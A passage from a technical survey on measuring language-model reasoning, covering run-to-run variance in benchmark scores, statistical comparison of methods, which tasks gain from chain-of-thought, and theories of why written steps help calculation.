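Some of the largest swings occur on benchmarks with only a few dozen questions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each with different random seeds. The benchmarks included AIME'24 and AMC'23, a similar set of 40 competition problems.

One paper reports that the standard deviation in accuracy between seeds is 5 to 15 points. Its results table shows mostly 3 to 9 points on AIME'24, so the 15 may be the gap between the best and worst runs. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the standard deviation was 4.8 points on AIME'24 and only 0.3 on MATH-500, which has almost 17 times as many problems.

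Variation this large can make a model look improved when it isn't. Several teams had trained that model further with reinforcement learning and reported better scores, including Open-RS, which reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models under the same conditions, with ten seeds each. The original averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, and the three Open-RS versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, differences small enough to be due to chance. Another version, DeepScaleR, averaged 37.0%, a real improvement.

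For small benchmarks, they advise using at least ten seeds and reporting the standard deviation along with the average. They also recommend publishing the prompts, code and models' replies, and using software that recognizes equivalent answers.

Scores vary less from run to run on larger benchmarks, but still enough to obscure the small improvements that many papers report. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing real software problems. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A 2-point gain from a single run of a new agent might therefore be due to chance.

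### How many runs a five-point difference needs

The answer depends on s, the standard deviation of a single run. If two methods have n runs each and the same s, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their averages is:

difference ± t · s · √(2/n)

The factor t comes from a statistical table and is a little over 2 for the numbers of runs here. Potamitis and colleagues assumed an s of 4 points for a moderately noisy combination of method and benchmark, and several of their combinations turned out to be at least that noisy. Suppose one method averages 45% and another 40%:

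- With 5 runs each, the interval is 5 ± 2.31 × 4 × √(2/5) = 5 ± 5.8, or −0.8 to 10.8.
- With 10 runs each, it is 5 ± 2.10 × 4 × √(2/10) = 5 ± 3.8, or 1.2 to 8.8.

The first interval includes zero, so five runs each can't rule out that the methods are equally good. Ten runs each can.

A researcher planning an experiment needs a few more runs, because a true difference of 5 points will often look smaller in the data. For a 90% chance of detecting it, each method needs about 15 runs. The number falls to 5 if s is 2.1 points and rises to about 20 if s is 4.8, as it was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME'24. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs of each agent when s is 1.5, even for an 80% chance.

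Repeating a benchmark doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from its choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 questions correctly. Even if each model gives the same answers every time, another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse their order, because the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 5 points. The confidence intervals in ReasonBENCH don't include this uncertainty, because they describe repeated runs on fixed sets of 50 to 109 questions.

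Comparing two models question by question makes smaller differences detectable, since models tend to find the same questions hard. On HumanEval, which has 164 tasks, two models that each solve about half the tasks must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if each is run once and only their overall scores are compared. Matching the results by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

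### Right once and right every time

A model with 90% accuracy may get the same 90% of questions right on every run and fail the rest, or it may get each question right nine times out of ten. A user who can learn which questions the first model fails may prefer it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often current models get the same question right every time.

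The benchmark has 136 groups of four closely related questions, written to be easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, single-try accuracy is c/6, and the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

For c = 5, these are 83% and 33%. The strictest score multiplies the second figure across the four questions in a group to give the chance that all 16 answers are right. One wrong answer among the group's 24 lowers this score from 100% to 33%.

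| Model, at its highest tested effort | One answer right | Four answers to one question right | All 16 answers in a group right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 89.2% | 67.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The last column makes the best models look less consistent than they are. GPT-6.2 Astra loses only 0.3 points when it must answer the same question correctly four times. The rest of its drop comes from having to answer four different questions correctly, one of which it may fail every time. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, loses 14 points on repeated tries, so its answers do vary from run to run. On average across the 18 models in the main comparison, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions a model always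 failed and half from questions it sometimes failed.

These scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their test models got wrong, and more than half include a picture. Most of the tested models came out after the team finished writing the questions, which makes the comparison fairer.

Unlike in ReasonBENCH, more reasoning made many of these models more consistent. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 79.3% of individual answers right, and it got all four answers right on 71.4% of questions, a gap of 7.9 points. At maximum effort, the gap was 2.5 points. Gemini 4 Neon, however, did as well at low effort as at its highest setting.

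The two studies can both be right. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, its accuracy has little room to vary, so anything that brings accuracy close to 100% also makes it more consistent. Most scores in ReasonBENCH were far below that.

The benefit of more reasoning also depended heavily on the task. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score for getting all 16 answers right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about what a picture shows.

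## Which kinds of task gain from chain-of-thought

In 2022, chain-of-thought raised scores sharply on GSM8K but barely or not at all on CommonsenseQA. Two benchmarks can differ in many ways, so finding out which difference matters requires testing many more benchmarks. Sprague and colleagues collected results from 110 papers, then ran 14 models on 20 datasets. Their study, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is the main basis for the claim that chain-of-thought helps mostly with mathematics and symbolic tasks.

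### What 110 papers reported

The survey began with all 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024. An automatic filter kept the 516 that mentioned chain-of-thought at least twice. From these, Sprague and colleagues hand-picked the 110 that tested the same model on the same dataset with and without chain-of-thought. This gave them 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets.

The survey left out methods that call the model several times, such as self-consistency and tree search, and models that use external tools. It therefore measures what a single chain of thought adds to a direct answer. When a paper tried several prompts, the survey used the best result for each method. This may favor chain-of-thought a little, since papers probably try more versions of the chain-of-thought prompt than of the direct one.

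The team sorted the datasets into 14 categories by what the task involved, without regard to the scores. Chain-of-thought improved results by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three categories, average accuracy rose from 45.5% with direct answers to 56.9% with chain-of-thought. Across the other categories, which include commonsense, reading comprehension, translation and text classification, it rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

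Chain-of-thought is hard to justify for a gain of 0.7 points when it takes several times as much compute as a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues point out that it would be fairer to compare methods using equal compute, for example by combining direct answers to several prompts.

Some papers reported large gains outside the three categories. The team examined the ten largest and found a symbolic element in several of them. The largest gain was on BIG-Bench Hard, which the team had classed as a mixed dataset although most of its tasks are symbolic. Navigate is nominally a spatial task, but the model mainly has to count steps. MMLU's questions on moral scenarios require two separate judgements and then the option that combines them.

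The last of these explanations is weak because, by its standard, almost any question with two parts is partly symbolic. The team also looked for symbolic elements only where gains were large. The category averages don't depend on these explanations. A few large gains remain unexplained, including those on ScienceQA, a set of questions from the natural and social sciences, and on a task in which models state how confident they are.

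### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

Published results come from different prompts, models and scoring programs, so Sprague and colleagues kept these as uniform as they could in their own experiments and used greedy decoding throughout. The models ranged from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best available in mid-2024. When asked for a direct answer, the models typically gave it within the first 60 characters, which left little room for reasoning.

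The 20 datasets fall into five categories:

- Mathematical: GSM8K, a version of it with larger numbers called GSM8K-Hard, MATH, and the science questions of GPQA.
- Symbolic: BIG-Bench Hard and two sets of formal logic problems written in ordinary language.
- Knowledge: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU Pro, and two sets of science questions.
- Soft reasoning: problems in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference, such as the MuSR mysteries and questions from the American law school admission test.
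- Commonsense: CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and three others.

The table shows accuracy with direct answers and with chain-of-thought, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Category | Average of 14 models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 → 50.2 (+27.6) | 36.5 → 63.3 (+26.8) | 38.7 → 59.0 (+20.3) | 15.9 → 53.5 (+37.6) |
| Symbolic | 45.2 → 56.1 (+10.9) | 55.7 → 68.3 (+12.6) | 53.2 → 67.1 (+13.9) | 43.8 → 52.3 (+8.5) |
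| Knowledge | 73.3 → 77.5 (+4.2) | 82.9 → 88.6 (+5.7) | 83.8 → 88.8 (+5.0) | 65.2 → 71.3 (+6.1) |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 → 60.3 (+2.0) | 65.9 → 74.0 (+8.1) | 67.6 → 75.7 (+8.1) | 54.4 → 49.4 (−5.0) |
| Commonsense | 74.8 → 75.7 (+0.9) | 87.3 → 87.7 (+0.4) | 84.3 → 85.8 (+1.5) | 64.0 → 66.1 (+2.1) |

The order of the averages matches the survey fairly well, with mathematics and symbolic tasks well ahead of the rest. The gain in mathematics would be even larger without GPQA; GPT-4o's, for example, would rise from 26.8 to 36.5 points. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% on GPQA, about what guessing gives on questions with four options. Llama 2 7B had the highest GPQA score with chain-of-thought despite having the lowest average in every category, which suggests a fault in the setup.

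Comparing gains in points puts commonsense questions at a slight disadvantage. The models already answered 74.8% of them correctly without reasoning, so a gain of 27.6 points was impossible. We can instead divide each gain by the share of questions the models got wrong without reasoning. By this measure, chain-of-thought removes an average of 36% of the errors in mathematics, 20% on symbolic tasks, 16% on knowledge, 5% on soft reasoning and 4% on commonsense. The order stays the same, but knowledge questions move much closer to symbolic ones.

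Adding worked examples to both the direct-answer and chain-of-thought prompts made little difference, except on MuSR's problems about dividing a team among several jobs. Without an example, chain-of-thought lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on these problems from 55.2% to 48.8%. With one example in each prompt, accuracy was 54.4% for direct answers and 90.0% for chain-of-thought. Sprague and colleagues think an example helped because the last step is hard to describe but clear once shown. A model may therefore gain nothing from chain-of-thought on a task because the prompt hasn't made the procedure clear, even if written reasoning could help.

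### The equals sign in MMLU

Chain-of-thought raised accuracy on MMLU, where only some questions are mathematical, by about 2 to 6 points. To see which questions were responsible, Sprague and colleagues split them by whether the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. The contributions of the two groups add up to the total gain.

| Model | Total gain on MMLU | Points from questions with "=" | Points from the rest | Share from "=" |
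|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 10% |

GPT-4o's gain from chain-of-thought was concentrated in questions with an equals sign. These made up only 10.3% of the questions in its run, and its accuracy on them rose by about 2.4 / 0.103 = 23 points. On the remaining 89.7%, it rose by about 1.8 / 0.897 = 2 points.

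Sprague and colleagues write that as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought on MMLU comes from questions with an equals sign. That is roughly the figure for Llama 3.1 70B, which gained only 1.9 points in total, but the median over the 14 models is 62%. They also describe accuracy on the other questions as almost identical with and without chain-of-thought. This is fair for Llama 3.1 70B but less so for GPT-4o, which gained 2 points on those questions. They make up nine-tenths of MMLU's about 14,000 questions, so a gain of that size is very unlikely to be chance.

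The evidence for the claim is stronger on MMLU Pro, where 35% to 44% of questions have the marker and those questions account for a median of 89% of the gain. Much of the gain in subjects other than mathematics also came from calculations. Business, for example, was among the subjects that improved most, and many of its questions involve calculating amounts of money.

The equals sign is still a crude marker, since a logic puzzle can be symbolic without containing one. The marker also depends partly on what the model wrote. If a question calls for an equation but the model never sets one up and gets the answer wrong, the question counts as having no equals sign. This makes the gain on marked questions look larger than it would be over all questions that need a calculation. Because the marker depends partly on the model's output, a user often can't use it beforehand to decide whether a chain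 of thought is worth using.

The team found the marker by training a simple program to predict, from the words in the questions and replies, where chain-of-thought would help. The equals sign alone predicted this as well as the whole program did. The data came from MMLU and MMLU Pro, so a test on other benchmarks would make the result more convincing. The marker indicates where gains occur but doesn't establish that calculation causes them. The team studied that separately by having models plan a solution in one stage and carry it out in another.

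### Gains outside mathematics and logic

Sprague and colleagues also tested whether the smaller gains were statistically significant. The knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense categories contain 13 datasets, which makes 182 comparisons for 14 models. At the usual threshold of 5%, about nine of these would look significant by chance even if chain-of-thought did nothing. They therefore divided the threshold by the number of comparisons:

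0.05 / 182 ≈ 0.00027

Of the 182 comparisons, 59 passed. MMLU and MMLU Pro accounted for 26 of these, out of a possible 28, which the team attributes mainly to mathematical questions. StrategyQA accounted for 10 and MuSR for 6. The other 17 were spread over the remaining nine datasets.

A threshold this strict excludes most chance differences, but it also excludes many real gains. Suppose a dataset has 250 questions, and exactly one of the two methods is right on 30% of them. Chain-of-thought would need to lead by about 12 percentage points to pass. The 123 comparisons that failed are therefore weak evidence that chain-of-thought had no effect.

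The soft reasoning results fit least well with the claim that chain-of-thought helps mainly with symbolic tasks. The average gain was only 2.0 points, but results varied widely between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored highest in this category, each gained 8.1 points, while Qwen 2 7B lost 5.0. Chain-of-thought removed 24% of GPT-4o's errors on soft reasoning, almost as much as the 28% it removed on symbolic tasks and far more than the 3% it removed on commonsense questions.

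MuSR accounted for about three-fifths of this gain for GPT-4o and more than three-quarters for Claude. MuSR is partly symbolic, so the gain partly fits Sprague and colleagues' account. But the weaker models read the same stories and mostly gained less. Perhaps writing down facts from a story helps only when a model is good enough at extracting them. If so, an average over 14 models from 2024 or earlier may understate how much chain-of-thought helps better models.

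### Answer formats and memorized answers

In this study, the type of task overlaps with the type of answer. The model must produce its own answer in three of the four mathematical datasets, but it chooses from fixed options in 11 of the 13 knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense datasets. A model may need less written work to choose from options, so the answer format might explain the pattern.

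Some results from Sprague and colleagues suggest that answer format can't fully explain where chain-of-thought helps. On MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, which are multiple choice, chain-of-thought raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 46.8% to 88.4%. On MuSiQue, which asks for short answers that combine several facts, it lowered average accuracy across all the models by about one percentage point. On BiGGen Bench, models write free-form replies that another model grades from 1 to 5. Planning the reply first raised the share of grades of 4 or better by less than one percentage point on average, but by 12 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

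Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, compared subjects and formats more systematically, using training rather than prompts. They had a large Qwen model answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off. They then trained some small models on the replies with reasoning and others on those without. The table shows how many points the reasoning version gained at each model size (in billions of parameters) after training on a general set of 1.3 million questions.

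| Test questions | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, multiple choice | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| General, open-ended | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |

At all three sizes, mathematics gained more than general questions in the same format. Boizard and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the format predicts the value of reasoning better than the subject does, because they consider the length of replies as well as accuracy. In their comparison, replies with reasoning were about 7 times as long on open-ended questions and 10 to 15 times as long on multiple-choice ones.

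The gains on general questions are much larger than those Sprague and colleagues found for commonsense, but the two studies measure different things, because training on reasoning changes the model itself and a prompt doesn't. The replies without the reasoning mode could also contain worked steps, so for mathematics at least, the study compares short working with long working. In one published example, the reply to a calculus problem is about 1,400 characters long with the mode off and 11,200 with it on.

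Memorization could also shrink the measured gain from chain-of-thought, because a model that saw a benchmark's questions and answers during training can give the answer directly. Sprague and colleagues offer several reasons to trust the overall pattern anyway. Small models, which can memorize less, show the same pattern. Models answering directly scored low on GSM8K-Hard, so they can't have memorized many of its answers. Some of the datasets were new, and the survey includes older models.

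These arguments are more reassuring for mathematics than for commonsense. Chain-of-thought barely helps on CommonsenseQA, which dates from 2019, but it substantially helps the best models on the newer MuSR. Memorization would explain that difference, but so would the formal rules behind MuSR's stories. Llama 2 7B also gained nothing on commonsense questions, even though it scored only 51.4% when answering directly. This result counts against memorization.

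### Tests on newer models

In the closest recent check, Ariel and colleagues also compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, mainly on 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. The median gain was 0.7 points on HotpotQA, the only one of their four benchmarks without much calculation or formal logic. This matches the survey's average gain for its less symbolic categories. Among the third of models that gained most, the average gain was 69 points on GSM8K, 56 on MATH-500 and 26 on BIG-Bench Hard. Comparing the best third with a median exaggerates the difference between tasks, but these figures show that very large gains still occur in mathematics.

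HotpotQA is only one benchmark and can't represent every non-symbolic task. Its questions came with passages to read, so the test has little bearing on commonsense reasoning. The pattern was also much weaker for the strongest model, Qwen4-Max. With its reasoning mode off, it gained only 2.7 points from chain-of-thought on MATH-500, largely because it often wrote out its working even when asked for just the answer.

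Other studies switch a model's built-in reasoning mode on and off. They test chain-of-thought prompting less directly, because the built-in mode usually produces much longer reasoning than a prompt does. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B scored 24% on AIME'24 with the mode off and 63% with it on. This gap may understate the benefit of reasoning, since replies averaged 4,062 tokens even with the mode off. *DynamicMind* (2025) found that short, fast answers did reasonably well on commonsense questions but poorly on complex mathematics.

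*Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarizes similar findings from OptimalThinkingBench, a benchmark published in 2025. Reasoning generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. It gave little or no benefit in 72 other domains, and sometimes lowered accuracy on simple questions. But the tasks that gained little were mostly straightforward, such as recalling a fact, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a task's type from that of its difficulty.

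Chain-of-thought does seem to help more on difficult tasks. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested models as judges of other models' replies. On reasoning problems, the judge that reasoned first was right and the other wrong in 16.6% of cases, while the reverse happened in 1.7%, a net gain of about 15 points. On ordinary chat, both were right 93.4% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Gains were also large on difficult chat, which doesn't obviously map onto any formal system.

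A symbolic task may gain nothing from chain-of-thought if it is easy enough. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests character operations that a short program can do perfectly, such as recognizing a palindrome. On four tasks that Gemma 4 31B almost always got right, its results were essentially the same with and without reasoning. Qwen3.6-27B did worse on palindromes when it reasoned. In 2022, PaLM 540B gained nothing on one-step arithmetic.

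## Why written steps help calculation most

A chain of thought could help a model work out what to calculate in a word problem, or help it do the calculation. Sprague and colleagues ran an experiment to separate these two effects. In one of their GSM8K examples, Courtney says there were 48 people, Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%, and the model must find how many people there were if Kelly is right. In the planning stage, the model has to see that 48 is 120% of the true number, so the answer is 48 / 1.2, not 48 minus 20%. In the execution stage, it does the division and gets 40.

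With worked examples in every prompt, the team compared direct answers and ordinary chain-of-thought with three methods that start from a formal plan:

- Plan with a direct answer: the model writes the plan as a short Python program, or in formal logic for a logic problem, and then gives the answer at once.
- Plan with written steps: the model writes the plan and then works through it.
- Plan with a tool: other software runs the plan, either a Python interpreter or a logic solver.

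### A good plan is not enough

The table gives the average accuracy of four models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini. ContextHub and FOLIO are sets of logic problems written in ordinary language. In deductive problems, the solver reasons from premises to a conclusion, and in abductive ones, from a result back to what explains it.

| Benchmark | Direct answer | Plan, direct answer | Plan, written steps | Chain-of-thought | Plan, tool |
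|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.1% | 27.9% | 77.6% | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| GSM8K-Hard | 8.1% | 10.4% | 38.1% | 38.2% | 60.1% |
| ContextHub, deductive | 44.1% | 52.8% | 60.8% | 61.5% | 83.9% |
| ContextHub, abductive | 44.0% | 51.3% | 55.2% | 50.8% | 69.7% |
| FOLIO | 62.3% | 60.8% | 63.4% | 63.3% | 58.9% |

On GSM8K, chain-of-thought raised the score by 57 points over answering directly, while a plan alone raised it by less than 2. The models could evidently plan, because 81% of the answers were right when a Python interpreter ran their programs. But they couldn't predict a program's output without writing out the steps. This agrees with the 2022 test in which LaMDA did no better on GSM8K when it wrote only an equation before answering.

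The evidence that written steps help mainly with execution is strong for arithmetic but weak for logic. On ContextHub's deductive problems, a plan alone gave half the gain from chain-of-thought. On its abductive problems, the plan gave a slightly larger gain than chain-of-thought.

The external tool was the best of the five methods in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. It was best for all four models on GSM8K-Hard, which has larger numbers, but for only one on GSM8K, where the numbers are small enough for a model to handle. Sprague and colleagues describe chain-of-thought as "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver.

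A tool also needs a plan that it can run. On FOLIO, where the tool never scored highest, the solver couldn't run 17% to 47% of the plans, depending on the model, and the team replaced those answers with random guesses. Assuming a third of the guesses were right, the plans from Llama 3.1 70B that ran gave the correct answer about 77% of the time, compared with 72% for chain-of-thought on the full set. The model may have formalized mostly the easier problems, but the solver itself probably wasn't the problem.

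Errors in arithmetic may account for only about half of chain-of-thought's 45-point drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM8K-Hard. Accuracy with an interpreter also fell, by 21 points, even though an interpreter divides large numbers as reliably as small ones. The models must have written worse plans for the altered problems, or the alterations must have spoiled some of the questions.

### What a written token adds

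Almost all language models are transformers, which process text in a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does many operations in parallel and passes its results to the next. A longer prompt adds operations to every layer but doesn't add layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares one pass through the stack to an electronic circuit that can become wider but never deeper. To continue a calculation beyond the last layer, the model has to write a token and read it back as input.

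Suppose five different cups stand in a row, and the task is to find their final order after a thousand swaps listed in the prompt. A person would update the order after each swap. A model that answers directly has to combine all thousand swaps in a few dozen layers. If it writes down the order after every swap, each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so each step is easy.

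Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much a transformer can gain this way. The gain depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input, n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve (a class called TC⁰) |
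| About log n | At most, problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
| About n | Any problem that takes a fixed number of states to track, such as the cups, and possibly more |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which so few steps would help. Their main positive result is that t written tokens are enough to reproduce t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer:

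TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in t(n) steps, and the right side is the set that some transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens. In the proof, each token records what the machine changed at one step. The transformer uses these records to find the machine's current state and the symbol it is reading, then writes the next change.

The claim that no transformer can solve the cup problem directly at every length depends on the unproven conjecture, which most computer scientists believe, that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up. The positive results use a slightly idealized transformer and show only that suitable parameters exist. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes a related result for models with fixed numerical precision, in which written steps replace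 layers that the model would otherwise need.

The theorem also concerns inputs that can grow without limit, whereas the problem about Courtney takes two or three operations. It doesn't rule out a model with dozens of layers doing those in one pass. Models in 2024 mostly failed to do so on GSM8K because they hadn't learned how. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't settle whether commonsense questions need written steps. A single pass might be enough for a question that takes only one or two inferences, but the theorem doesn't show how many a given question takes.

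He and colleagues tested the idea on problems much like the cups, training small transformers to combine a list of up to 128 rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote out the running result solved lists of every length, but when the team erased that text before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without written steps solved only short lists, and adding layers let them solve somewhat longer ones. This fits the idea that depth is the limit.

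Erasing the reasoning of larger models on MATH-500 and AIME also lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing them. These results are weaker evidence about depth, because a finished chain of thought often contains the answer. When the models had only the first part of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

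### Facts that rarely appear together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) offers an explanation that does not involve depth. For example, articles about France name Paris as its capital, and articles about Paris describe an oceanic climate, but few texts mention "France's capital" and "oceanic climate" together. A model trained on such texts learns both facts but may not learn to connect France's capital directly to its climate. If the model is asked about the climate of France's capital, writing "the capital of France is Paris" lets it use one fact and then the other.

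In terms of probability, a model that has seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C, can still estimate C from A by summing over the possible values of B:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A)

Suppose A makes B 90% likely, and C has a probability of 80% with B and 10% without it. The probability of C given A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. Prystawski and colleagues proved that when training shows only neighboring pairs in a chain of variables, going through the intermediate steps gives a less biased estimate than estimating directly. In their proof, the trained model treats all values as equally likely for a pair of variables it has never seen together, so its direct estimate here would be 50%.

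They then trained small transformers on artificial data from ten networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training example showed only a small group of variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. On those pairs, models that first generated other variables gave more accurate probabilities than models that answered directly. The benefit appeared only when the groups contained variables that influenced each other, and it disappeared when the examples showed nearly all the variables at once. Generating irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. For pairs that had appeared together in training, direct estimates were almost perfect.

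This could explain the small gains on commonsense questions. People write about cups, rivers and waterfalls together, so a model may already have the connection it needs. Written steps also help less when the links between them are weak. If C in the example had a probability of 55% with B and 45% without it, the steps would give 54%, hardly better than a guess. Many everyday inferences have links about that weak. But the experiment used no natural language, and Prystawski and colleagues didn't measure which facts appear together in the training text behind any real benchmark, so it's unclear how much of the commonsense result this explains.

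Jiao and colleagues object that theories based on depth leave out a model's uncertainty about what it is supposed to do. In their account, worked examples show the model how to break a problem into smaller tasks that it learned in training. The planning experiment is evidence against this being the main explanation for arithmetic, because writing a program already breaks the problem down, and doing so added almost nothing. Their explanation fits MuSR's team problems better, where chain-of-thought helped Gemini 1.5 Flash only when the prompt included a worked example.

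### Small steps, large steps and accumulating errors

Every written step is also a chance to make a mistake. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, a chain of N steps is right with probability pᴺ. At 98% per step, 5 steps succeed 90% of the time, 20 steps 67% and 50 steps 36%. If the model caught and fixed half of its mistakes, its accuracy per step would in effect rise to 99%, and 20 steps would succeed 82% of the time instead of 67%.

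A model can write fewer steps by doing more in each, but larger steps are harder to get right. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, studied this trade-off. In a simple version of their model, a problem has T operations, the chain has N steps, and M is the largest number of operations that the model can attempt in one step. The chance of a wrong result at each step is T / (N · M), and there is a further chance σ of setting the step up wrongly. Apart from a constant factor, accuracy is then:

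A(N) = [(1 − σ) · (1 − T / (N · M))]ᴺ

With T = 24, M = 30 and σ = 1%, accuracy is 20% with one step, 35% with two, 40% with six and 35% with 24, so an intermediate number of steps works best. A more capable model has a higher M, which lowers the best number of steps.

Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on long additions and found the same pattern. On sums with 24 additions, chains of 24 steps were right 68% of the time, chains of 12 steps 89%, and chains of 5 steps 96%. That works out to 98.4% accuracy per step for the 24-step chains and 99.2% for the 5-step chains, so the bigger steps were more reliable. This is odd if the difficulty lies in the adding, since bigger steps involve more of it. Each step also copies out the rest of the sum, so copying errors may be the main problem, and the test may exaggerate how much small steps reduce accuracy in ordinary reasoning.

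In tests of real models, the team generated 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The number of steps at which accuracy peaked fell from 14 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 for one with 72 billion. On harder problems, the peak came at more steps. For the largest model, accuracy was as much as 40 points higher at the best length than at the longest, but picking the best of several noisy averages inflates that difference. A solution may also be long because the model was struggling, in which case shortening it wouldn't help.

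The best chain length seems to depend on how many steps the problem needs. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that accuracy on GSM8K peaked at two or three steps, about as many as its problems require, and then fell, most sharply in small models. Chains can also be too short. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that a model gets a given question right only if its chain exceeds a certain number of tokens. Models trained to reason at length often write more than is useful, and *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that their shortest chain for a question is right more often than their longest.

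### When to hand the work to a tool

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) looked for the point at which a model's own written steps become unreliable. In their main test, a model must turn one order of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbors. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. Across twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% at depths between 19 and 31.

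Guo and colleagues argue that errors become more likely as a chain grows because the model's attention spreads over more text. For GPT-4o, they estimate a per-step error rate of 2% plus 0.1 percentage points for every step already taken. At that rate, a 20-step chain has about a 54% chance of being error-free, compared with 67% if the error rate stayed at 2%. The chance falls to 50% at about 22 steps. Keeping it at 95% or higher limits the chain to two steps.

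These rates come from fitting a curve to the accuracy scores, not from counting errors at each step. The model has to find the right swaps as well as keep track of them, so some failures on deep puzzles may be failures of search. The small gains from other remedies are more convincing evidence. Telling the models how many swaps to use added 5.7 points on average, and encouraging longer reasoning added about 1. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 ideal solutions also added about 1, though a larger model or more data might have done better.

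On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the models scored 17% to 42% with chain-of-thought and 76% to 94% with a program that searches for the solution. This is close to the largest benefit a tool could have, since the program solves the entire puzzle without mistakes. The tool did better at every depth, so there was no point at which it suddenly became worthwhile. On short problems, the models were right often enough without it that the extra step might not be worth the trouble. None of the twelve models is current, so the range of 19 to 31 may be out of date, but errors can accumulate in the same way for any model that works through the steps itself.

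Guo and colleagues note that most GSM8K-style problems take far fewer steps than this, which fits the finding that an interpreter seldom beat chain-of-thought there. A tool helps most when the calculation is long or the numbers are large, the answer must be exact, and the model can reliably translate the problem into something the tool can run. Models can't reliably translate FOLIO problems this way, and the same is usually true of commonsense questions.

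### Several steps but little calculation

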